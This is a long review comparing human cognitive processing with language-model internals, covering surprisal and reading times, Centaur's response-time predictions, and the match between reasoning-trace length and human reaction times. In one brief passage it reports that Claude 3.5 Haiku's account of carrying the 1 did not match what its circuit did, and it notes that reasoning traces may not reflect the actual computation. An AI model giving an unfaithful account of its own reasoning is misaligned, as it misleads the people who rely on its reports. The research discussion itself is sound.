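Inspecting a system's intermediate steps can settle some questions that timing and errors leave open. Psychologists argued for decades about whether the comparisons in memory search happen one after another or all at once. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers can see that the estimate and the last digit develop in parallel, and they can change one of them to test whether the answer depends on it. This evidence is enough to show that the model did not produce 95 by the school method.

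The model may still add the way some people do, because people don't all use the school method in their heads. One adult may work out 36 + 60 − 1, and another may add the tens first and then the units. Someone who reasons that the answer must be in the nineties and end in 5 comes fairly close to what the circuit does. Applying Buller's condition means comparing intermediate states, which researchers can observe directly only in the model. They have to infer a person's states from response times, errors and reports, which can be ambiguous, as children's borrowing and adults' simple sums have shown. Inspecting the model can rule out a match with a particular human procedure, but it can't establish which procedure a person uses.

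### Predicting people's mistakes from a model

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, try to avoid this problem by using a model's internals to predict what people get wrong. They start from the observation that people, too, can know a rule but apply it inconsistently. In earlier work by Lupyan, people who could state the rule for even numbers were slow to recognise 798 as even and often mistook it for odd. Many who got it right still called it "less even" than 400.

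The new study uses everyday situations. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to choose where the painting is now. The answer is still north, and the logic is the same if the painting is replaced with a city. Yet the 142 participants were right 58% of the time about nearby objects such as paintings and 64% of the time about distant ones such as cities. Their overall accuracy was 71%. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, so they were not simply guessing.

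Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same problems to 46 language models. The model gemma-4-12b, which was 61% accurate, matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of problem type and wording, its preference for the correct answer correlated with human accuracy at r = 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, but both matched people's errors less well.

The researchers then examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They ran the model on a problem, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a slightly different problem, and measured how much the answer shifted. They classed a head as sensitive to abstract structure if changing "north" to "south" shifted the answer most, and as sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" did. They used 2,730 pairs of problems.

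Content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than abstract heads did. With six or more heads of each kind, they explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation between problems. The advantage was between 0.3 and 5 points after allowing for the type of problem, how the question was framed, and how common or predictable the wording was. Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the match with people much more than switching off random heads did, while switching off abstract heads reduced it less than switching off random ones.

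These experiments are good evidence about why the model makes humanlike errors, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle that people and the model share a mechanism. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the model's accuracy more than the other removals did, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. In a follow-up set of problems, only the content varied within each scenario, so a head that ignores content could hardly predict differences between those problems, however people solved them.

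People and the model are clearly sensitive to the same cues, but more than one procedure could produce that sensitivity. In the follow-up, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the story had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. People may choose "warmer" because they associate "stew" with "stove", which would be pattern matching of the kind the paper describes. Or they may assume that a story would mention the stove only if Ali were heating the stew, and then reason correctly from that assumption. Adding that nobody moves the stew from the table would help to distinguish these explanations. It should remove most of the errors if people are making that assumption, and fewer if they are responding to the pair of words.

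## Language models that spend the same computation on every word

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that send every token through the same stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the earlier tokens and transforms the result, and the last layer's output becomes a probability for every token that could come next. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and runs all of them whether the next word is obvious or almost impossible to guess.

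The amount of arithmetic per word varies a little. A token late in a text needs more multiplications than an early one, because each layer processes information from all the tokens before it. A rare word may consist of several tokens, each of which needs its own pass through the layers. But if a simple sum and a difficult riddle have the same number of tokens, the pass that produces the first token of the answer takes the same number of multiplications for both.

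The complexity profile of a single pass therefore doesn't change with difficulty. Under Pylyshyn's rule for merging steps, a pass over a text of fixed length counts as one operation. People take longer over harder words and choices, so if their times reflect their basic steps, a single pass is not complexity equivalent to what they do. The number of layers can't be correlated with people's response times, because it never varies.

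Researchers have instead compared people's times with a model's probabilities, with how those probabilities change from layer to layer, and with the model's errors. Each comparison needs its own linking hypothesis to connect the model with people's times.

### Surprisal and reading time

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

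With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a word gains one bit each time its probability halves. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, a word takes more effort to process the higher its surprisal. In the simplest version, the relationship is a straight line:

reading time = a + b × surprisal

Here a is the time that doesn't depend on how predictable the word is, and b is the cost of each bit. Suppose that a is 250 milliseconds and b is 4, and that a model assigns these probabilities after "She spread butter on the":

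| Next word | Probability | Surprisal in bits | Predicted time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 1/2 | 1 | 254 |
| bread | 1/8 | 3 | 262 |
| table | 1/1,024 | 10 | 290 |

The probability falls much more from "toast" to "bread" than from "bread" to "table", but the predicted reading time rises by only 8 milliseconds in the first case and by 28 in the second. If reading time is linear in log probability, readers must be sensitive to differences between words that are all very unlikely.

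*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites studies in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages, and one in which reading time rose linearly with surprisal across more than 2.2 million measurements from six English datasets. Some of these studies track readers' eyes, and others use self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word. Researchers first predict reading times from simpler properties, such as a word's length and frequency, and then check how much surprisal improves the prediction.

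The linear relation between surprisal and reading time doesn't show how readers process words. A reader who found each word by binary search among the candidates would need about one step per bit of surprisal, but any other process whose time rises linearly with surprisal would fit too. The prediction doesn't depend on how much computation the model does, so a printed table of the same probabilities would fit reading times equally well. The linking hypothesis is that people do more work on unexpected words, and the model is used only to estimate how unexpected each word is.

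A model can predict text too well for its surprisal to match human reading times. Earlier studies had mostly found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights, on self-paced reading times from 181 people and eye movements from another 10. In every family, the fit got worse with each increase in model size.

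The larger models erred mainly by assigning too high a probability to nouns, adjectives and especially names. For example, a model trained on thousands of articles about a minor politician may give the surname a high probability after the first name, while a reader who has never heard of the politician still slows down there. Oh and Schuler concluded that large models memorise too much text for their predictions to match human expectations.

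Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training text separately. For most models of a contemporary size, more training improved the fit to reading times up to about two billion tokens and worsened it afterwards, which helps to explain the conflicting results. By one estimate, GPT-2 was trained on about 15 billion tokens and the OPT models on about 180 billion, so both were well past two billion. But the amount of text can't explain every difference, because Oh and Schuler found that OPT models usually fitted better than GPT-2 models of similar size.

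More recent work questions whether surprisal should be calculated only from a model's last layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), by Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues, also calculates it from intermediate layers, using a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into probabilities to the activity of an earlier layer. Across 30 models, intermediate layers fitted self-paced reading and early eye movements better than the last layer did. The poor fit of large models may therefore come partly from the choice of layer. However, Riccio and Maturo point out that the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This favours the intermediate layers, because there are many to choose from and only one last layer.

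Surprisal from the last layer also fails to predict how much readers slow down on garden-path sentences, which lead them into a wrong interpretation. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". Models give such words a high surprisal, but Oh and Schuler cite two studies in which the predicted delay was far too short. At 4 milliseconds per bit, a word would have to be 50 bits more surprising, or about a quadrillion times less probable, to add a delay of 200 milliseconds. Readers probably do something at "fell", such as reanalysing the sentence, that they don't do at a word that is merely unusual.

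In 2026 Kuribayashi and colleagues improved predictions for these sentences by combining surprisal with the change in a model's probabilities between its first and last layers. A large change could correspond to a reader's change of mind. The improved predictions may still underestimate the delay.

### Where in the network a prediction settles

If one question needs more processing than another, its correct answer might become the leading answer in a later layer of the network. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) tested this idea on 18 language models and two vision models. In one task, 56 people typed the capitals of countries and American states whose largest city is not the capital. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but people might be tempted to answer Chicago. The researchers recorded how long people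 took and how often they pressed backspace.

They used the logit lens to compare the two answers at every layer. If Springfield overtakes Chicago at layer 30 of 40 and stays ahead, the "time to decision" is 30. Another measure is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, a medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, typically favoured that answer in its middle layers and the correct one at the end. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the tempting answer throughout, while the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, always favoured the correct one.

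Adding measures like these to the last layer's probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. But many combinations of model, measure and task explained almost none of the variation between questions. Larger models predicted people better on some tasks and worse on others.

Riccio and Maturo applied a similar idea to reading. They calculate a word's surprisal after every layer and ask where in the network it changes. Their measure, resolution depth, is an average of the positions of the layers, weighted by how much the surprisal changes at each one:

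D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

In this formula, sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the position of the middle of that layer, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. In a network with four layers, the positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Two words can start and finish with the same surprisal but have very different depths:

| Word | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Resolution depth |
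|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Settles late | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 0.81 |

For the first word, the surprisal falls by 6 bits and then by 2, so D = (0.125 × 6 + 0.375 × 2)/8 = 0.19.

The researchers used ten models and 81,957 words from eight collections of reading times. People read words that settled late, and the words just after them, more slowly than equally surprising words that settled early. The effect was very small. Adding resolution depth, which measures how late a word settles, improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by 0.00026 per word, making each observed reading time about 0.026% more likely on average. When the researchers treated the eight collections as a sample of all such collections, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

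The controls are more convincing. Resolution depth predicted reading times better than the same measure with the layers in random order in seven of the eight collections, and untrained networks did not improve the predictions. So the order of the steps a trained model takes to reach its prediction seems to carry a little information about reading.

The depth at which a prediction settles doesn't measure resource use, even if the effect is strong, because a model whose answer settles at layer 10 of 40 still runs the other 30. Some systems stop once the answer looks settled, and those would use less computation on an easy question. In a standard transformer, layer measures are closer to what Pylyshyn called intermediate state evidence, though the comparison is loose. Hu and colleagues match summaries of the whole pass with people's behaviour and don't claim that any particular layer corresponds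 to a moment in human thought.

A model called Mamba calculates a number that appears to be a more direct counterpart to time. Mamba isn't a transformer. It keeps a running memory, which it updates at each token as if some amount of time had passed, and it calculates that amount, the timestep, from the input. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* that each word's timestep predicted reading times even after allowing for GPT-2's surprisal. But an update with a long timestep takes no more operations than one with a short timestep. The timestep therefore doesn't measure how much work the model does, just as the response time printed by a program that looks up Sternberg's digits in one step doesn't measure how long the lookup took.

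### Centaur and the time people take to choose

Researchers have also used entropy to try to predict how long people take to make decisions. Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. Two equally likely responses have an entropy of 1 bit, while responses with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of only 0.47 bits because the outcome is easier to predict. According to Hick's law, a finding from the 1950s, response time increases linearly with entropy.

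Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied this law to Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that they trained to predict people's choices. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, all described in plain English. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained only additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

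The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. The average surprisal of those choices, in natural logarithms, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. So Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It predicted better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its advantage when the researchers changed a game about spaceships into one about magic carpets, a story that was not in its training data.

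Binz and colleagues used regression to predict response times from the entropy of Centaur's predictions for nearly four million choices. Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for those of the specialised models. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the paper, reported 58%, 40% and 38% respectively. The draft used the untransformed times and entropies, whereas the published version used their logarithms.

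These percentages are conditional R² values, which also count variation that the regression attributes to differences between groups, such as slow and fast participants. Entropy alone may therefore explain much less than 87%. Because the regression takes logarithms of both quantities, it fits a power curve, which is generally not the straight line of Hick's law.

Centaur does the same amount of computation for a choice it predicts with 99% confidence as for one it predicts with 50%. The regression converts Centaur's uncertainty into a response time, on the assumption that people hesitate when their choice is hard to predict. That is plausible, because people tend to disagree about close decisions and also take longer over them. But a count of how many people chose each option would contain some of the same information, even though the count is not a mental process.

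Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the conditions it was trained on. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025, *Science*) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, and that it could be made to respond in 1 millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that the model lacks even the most basic constraints on human cognition.

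The memory result is more informative than the response time. A transformer can look back at every token in its context, so it can copy a digit from far back in a list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that this context has no counterpart to the human working-memory limit of three or four items, and that nothing in it decays or interferes with anything else. In Pylyshyn's terms, people and Centaur differ in their functional architecture. Centaur produces only text, so its 1-millisecond response time is presumably a number it wrote, which shows that its text can be unrealistic but doesn't measure its processing speed.

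Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that all of Centaur's responses take the same time and that its speed depends on the computer it runs on. They add that a theory of cognition should rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could probably learn to predict this behaviour if it appeared in its training data.

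In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) apply Pylyshyn's idea of strong equivalence. They imagine a demon, named after him, that can describe any task completely, including the procedure used to carry it out. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds that the task is always to read the beginning of a story about an experiment and predict the next token. They conclude that Centaur is not a general model of the mind, however many experiments it covers.

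This argument depends on how finely the demon describes the procedure. At a coarse enough level, people also do the same thing in every experiment, turning what they see and hear into movements. Claude 3.5 Haiku is always predicting the next token, but it adds 36 and 59 using features that it wouldn't need for most other text. Centaur may also use different internal procedures for a gamble and a memory test. If it does, a demon that included those procedures in its description would not find all 160 tasks identical.

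Centaur also saw each person's earlier choices before predicting the next one, which helped its predictions. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this matters with a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. The rule "repeat the last choice" would correctly predict most choices of a player who switches once, but a simulation that used the rule to make its own choices would never switch.

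When the researchers let Centaur play on its own, it adapted to the swap less clearly than the original Llama, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. They compared it with a simulated learner in this game and with human data in another, where people explore more if they have more choices left. Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike scores and exploration in the same game, so whether Centaur appears humanlike depends partly on which aspect of behaviour researchers measure. Where its behaviour differs from people's, it isn't even weakly equivalent to them.

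Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the wording of some multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before the change, which suggests it relied on patterns in its training data rather than the instruction. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not address Centaur's success with new participants. Centaur's creators had not answered the outlet's questions before publication.

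Marcel Binz had already accepted part of the criticism. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, at least "out of the box", but could serve as a benchmark for new theories. In an example of this use in the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule.

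Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model fitted about as well as Centaur. Comparing a proposed procedure with a system that predicts well by unknown means is useful because it shows how much the procedure leaves unexplained. Showing that people follow the new procedure still requires other evidence, such as their response times or the order in which they look at the ratings.

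A larger dataset won't remove the need for such evidence. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, including children and people from more cultures. A model trained on it may predict more kinds of behaviour, but it would still spend the same computation on easy and hard choices.

### Errors where people slow down

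A system that can't spend longer on a hard problem may get it wrong instead. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) tested this on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. People and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to find which of six drawings broke a geometric rule that the other five followed. The rules covered 37 concepts, such as parallel lines and squares.

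People took longer on concepts where the models were less accurate (r = −0.73). Budny and colleagues attribute this to serial processing. People can stay fairly accurate by taking more time to examine an image part by part, while the models lack a good way to do this.

The correlation alone is weak evidence for that explanation. The models' accuracy correlated just as closely with people's accuracy (r = 0.75) as with their response times, so some concepts may be harder in general. The models might also fail because they represent an image too vaguely, which would reduce their accuracy no matter how many steps they took. The correlations were even stronger for counting shapes (−0.97) and for judging whether rotated letters were mirror images (−0.88), but each was calculated from only a few averages. Human times rise steadily with the number of shapes or the angle, and almost any measure that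 falls steadily will correlate strongly with them.

The researchers got better evidence by giving overlapping shapes different colours. This made the models count the shapes much more accurately but did not make people significantly faster or more accurate. The researchers suggest that colours help a model refer to each shape in words. If so, people and models find the same overlapping shapes hard for partly different reasons.

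The researchers also let models do more computation. A model that writes out intermediate text makes another pass through its layers for every token, so its total computation is no longer fixed. Models trained to reason in this way counted separate shapes of different colours with 99.7% accuracy, but improved little when the shapes overlapped. A model that could crop and rotate images became nearly perfect on the rotated letters and perfect at counting separate shapes, but did not improve on overlapping ones. The extra steps evidently helped when the model could process one object at a time. The failures on overlapping shapes could mean that the models needed a different kind of step, as Budny and colleagues believe, or that they could not detect the shapes' boundaries well enough for any number of steps to help.

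## Reasoning-trace length and human reaction times

A reasoning model can use more computation on one problem than on another by writing a longer trace. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues asked whether such a model uses more computation on the problems that take people longer. Their paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. Within six months the journal had also published three letters criticizing it and three replies.

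The researchers gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, then compared people's average time on each problem with the number of tokens in R1's reasoning trace. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they didn't use the model's running time because it depends more on the computer than on how much work the model does. Pylyshyn set total running time aside for the same reason.

There were seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, later gave adapted versions of six of them to other models, using these numbers of problems and participants:

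| Task | What people do | Problems | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers written in digits | 84 | 60, for both kinds of arithmetic |
| Verbal arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers written in words | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | Reason from statements such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Combine relations, such as A before B and B before C | 84 | 310 |
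| Intuitive reasoning | Judge causes in short stories | 144 | 58 |

In the seventh task, the ARC challenge, people see pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. People took longest on this task, and models produced their longest reasoning traces on it. Arithmetic had the shortest reaction times and traces.

### What the correlations mean

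Within a task, R1's token counts correlated with people's times at r = 0.57 on average. A straight-line fit to the token counts would therefore account for about 32% (r²) of the variation in people's times. If both quantities follow bell curves, R1 would write the longer trace for whichever of two randomly chosen problems takes people longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlations behind the average differed widely between tasks. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, so the shared variation ranged from 12% to 79%.

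Some of the match may come from problem length, because a longer problem takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to restate and discuss. The researchers found the main result in R1 and in five other reasoning models whose weights are public.

For the comparison between tasks, the researchers averaged the times and token counts for each task, which left seven points. These correlated at r = 0.97. To estimate the uncertainty, a statistician can convert r into

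z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The error in z is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n points. For r = 0.97, z is 2.09, and with seven points the standard deviation is 1/√4 = 0.5. The 95% interval for z runs from 1.11 to 3.07, which converts back to an r between about 0.80 and 1.00. Even 0.80 is a strong correlation, but the calculation assumes that the seven tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, which they were not.

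A single extreme point can also greatly raise a correlation, and ARC was at the far end for both people and models. Hu and Wang left ARC out and found a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks, though they used different models. The same calculation for six points gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.99. The tasks clearly tend to have the same order for people and models, but six or seven averages can't show much more than that.

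### The exchange in PNAS

Marin Dujmović objected that a correlation between two systems' behaviour doesn't show that they share a mechanism. Hu and Wang recount that he compared a bird with a car. Both take longer to travel farther, for instance, so their travel times could correlate almost perfectly although only the bird flaps its wings.

De Varda and colleagues replied that the similarity in effort is still worth explaining, but at the rational level rather than the algorithmic one. An explanation at the rational level is about how a system with limited resources should divide its effort among problems. Almost any sensible method will need more work to solve a problem with more possibilities to rule out. Two systems can therefore adapt to the same problems in similar ways while working quite differently inside.

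The researchers do not claim that people and R1 run the same algorithm. They told MIT News that they still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does, and how those representations become solutions. This answers Dujmović, but makes the finding less surprising. Many methods that solve these problems would take longer on the harder ones, so a correlation is evidence about the method only if it extends to differences that other good methods wouldn't share.

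In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a trace affects the answer. Jeffrey Bowers, who also criticised Centaur, was a co-author. They ran six of the tasks on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at different reasoning-effort settings, and in one condition removed the trace altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks.

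Vankov and colleagues also looked at 12 sums. People took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. They argue that if trace length corresponded to human effort, longer traces should have improved the model's answers, and two-digit sums should have needed many more tokens. They suspect that the correlations come from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions. A model could learn from such data how long solutions to hard-looking problems usually are, without needing the extra length to solve them.

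De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect the main sources of a problem's complexity. One complaint was that models write long traces even for sums like 2 + 2. Hu and Wang, citing the reply, explain this as a floor effect, meaning that problems this easy are at the bottom of the scale and provide little evidence of how trace length grows on harder ones.

Davidson adds that imitation is only part of how reasoning models learn. Developers of many models, including R1, also reward correct solutions, which can affect how long the traces are. The match with people is weaker in models trained only to copy another model's traces, which is some evidence that rewards matter.

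The accuracy experiment shows that gpt-oss-120b often didn't need its trace, but the trace's length could still reflect how much work the model does when it writes one. Someone who checks a correct sum three times does more work and takes longer without becoming more accurate. But if the model can find the answer without a trace, the trace's length may mostly measure checking or explaining, while people's reaction times also include finding the answer.

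Vankov and colleagues also rejected De Varda and colleagues' broader claim that the results challenge the view that humanlike thinking requires symbols. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models manipulate symbols internally, so even a perfect match between people and models would not settle whether humanlike thinking requires symbols.

In the third letter, Yueqing Hu (not the Hu of the earlier study of network layers) raised a different doubt, that the words in a trace may help the model produce its next words without describing the computation that leads to the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 didn't match what its circuit had done, although the model gave that account after answering.

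De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to match the effort of human thinking. People's reports of their own thinking are not fully transparent either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in language.

This reply is convincing about length, because a longer trace takes more computation whatever its words mean. In this respect, token counts are better than response times that a program could simply print. They measure computation that the model actually performs, though it may not need that computation to solve the problem.

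### Effort settings and small differences in arithmetic

In May 2026 Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang tested whether the correlation between trace length and human reaction times changes when a model can reason for longer. They ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations within single tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but the averages were between 0.51 and 0.52 at every setting.

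Hu and Wang then used Bayes factors to compare two hypotheses, that the setting affects the match and that it doesn't. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Theirs were between 0.41 and 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference as if it did. By convention, researchers call evidence moderate only if this ratio is at least 3. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

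A more serious problem is that the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average length was almost the same at high and low effort. The difference was larger on the logic and relational tasks, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang write in their methods section that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change trace length. They nevertheless interpret the result as showing that the setting limits how much a model may write, while training has already determined how it divides its tokens among problems. That may be true, but the experiment can't show that the correlation would hold under a real change in effort.

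The same finding weakens part of Vankov and colleagues' case, because they used the same effort setting on one of the same models. If low and high effort produce traces of nearly the same length, we would expect nearly the same accuracy whether or not the trace matters. Their condition with no trace is better evidence.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, sums without a carry versus sums with one, two numbers versus three, and one digit versus two. They tested two models on problems written in digits and in words, which gave 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The harder problems had longer traces in all 16 comparisons at low and medium effort, and in 15 at high effort. People were also slower on the harder problems in all eight corresponding comparisons.

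The total of 47 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The three settings produced very similar traces for the same problems, so they mostly repeat the same 16 comparisons, and the two models come from the same family. Some comparisons also change the amount of text. For example, a third number makes a problem longer to read and copy, which could lengthen the trace even if the calculation were no harder.

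Carrying is a better test because 36 + 59 requires a carry and 32 + 54 doesn't, though the two problems are the same length. People were significantly slower with a carry when the numbers were written in digits (p = 0.007) but not when they were written in words (p = 0.26). The larger model showed the same pattern, with a significant difference only for digits, but the smaller model did not. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing more on difficult-looking problems is unlikely to produce such a specific match.

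It does count against the crudest form of that explanation, in which length depends only on the type of problem. But finding a significant effect in one format and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the effects differ in size. A model could also learn from worked solutions that carrying takes an extra line. Hu and Wang didn't adjust their within-task correlations for prompt length either.

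### Choosing the better explanation

A model might learn how long its trace should be from the visible structure of sums and syllogisms. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used problems without such a structure, which require finding the best explanation of incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. People choose between two explanations of what happened in between: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or his phone rang during a performance (the better explanation).

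In the experiment, 120 people each judged 40 of the 160 problems, so about 30 people answered each one. Their times correlated with the length of the problem at r = 0.67, which makes a control for length essential. Arthur used a partial correlation, which removes from both times and token counts whatever the length of the problem can predict, and then correlates what is left. The adjustment can be large. Suppose that token counts correlate at 0.5 with people's times and also at 0.5 with problem length. The partial correlation is then

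(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.67)/√((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.26

After this adjustment, all seven reasoning models still matched people to some extent. So did DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training for reasoning, which Arthur told to think step by step:

| Model | Partial correlation with human times | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 13% |
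| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.30 | 9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (non-reasoning) | 0.20 | 4% |

The order of this table only weakly supports Arthur's interpretation that reasoning traces capture something ordinary text generation doesn't. The closest comparison is between R1 and V3, and their difference was not significant (p = 0.217). The test treated the two correlations as coming from separate sets of problems, so a paired test on the same 160 problems might have detected a difference. Still, Qwen3-32B did hardly better than V3, and the differences among the reasoning models were much larger than the gap between R1 and V3. V3 matched people to some extent without special training for reasoning, so such training may strengthen the match without being its main cause.

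No model could have explained all the variation in people's times, because averages from about 30 people contain noise. Arthur estimated the limit by splitting the participants in half and checking how well one half's times predicted the other's. By this estimate, GPT-OSS-120B explained about 35% of the explainable variation.

Models are noisy too, because they usually choose each token with some randomness, controlled by a temperature setting, and a different early choice can lead to a much longer trace. The figures in the table come from single runs at temperature 0, where the model takes the most probable token each time. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at its recommended temperature, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For Qwen3-32B it rose from 0.23 to 0.32. For R1 it rose only from 0.33 to 0.37 over ten runs, which was not a significant change. Comparing one run of a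 model with the average of many people may therefore understate the match.

People and models also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems R1 got right and 47.8% on the ones it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. This is error evidence in Pylyshyn's sense, though the problems both got wrong may simply have had a tempting wrong option. Raising the effort setting improved the models' accuracy on the hardest third of problems. Vankov and colleagues might have found a larger effect on accuracy if more of their problems had been hard enough for the trace to matter.

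### Judging offensive posts

Davidson used a task with no correct answers. Davidson showed 1,854 people 15 pairs each of invented social media posts and asked them to choose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying the slurs. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to consider other things, such as the topic or the replies.

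People took about 31% longer when the slurs were the same, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. The posts were similar in length, and the training data is unlikely to have included worked solutions to these particular pairs, so simple imitation is a less plausible explanation. Davidson acknowledges that the models may have learned a general tendency to write more about close comparisons.

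The size of the correlation depended heavily on how many decisions went into each average:

| What Davidson averaged over | Number of groups | Correlation, by model | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single decisions) | 27,071 | 0.15 to 0.19 | Not estimated |
| Pairs with the same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Pairs with the same slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
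| Pairs with the same slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

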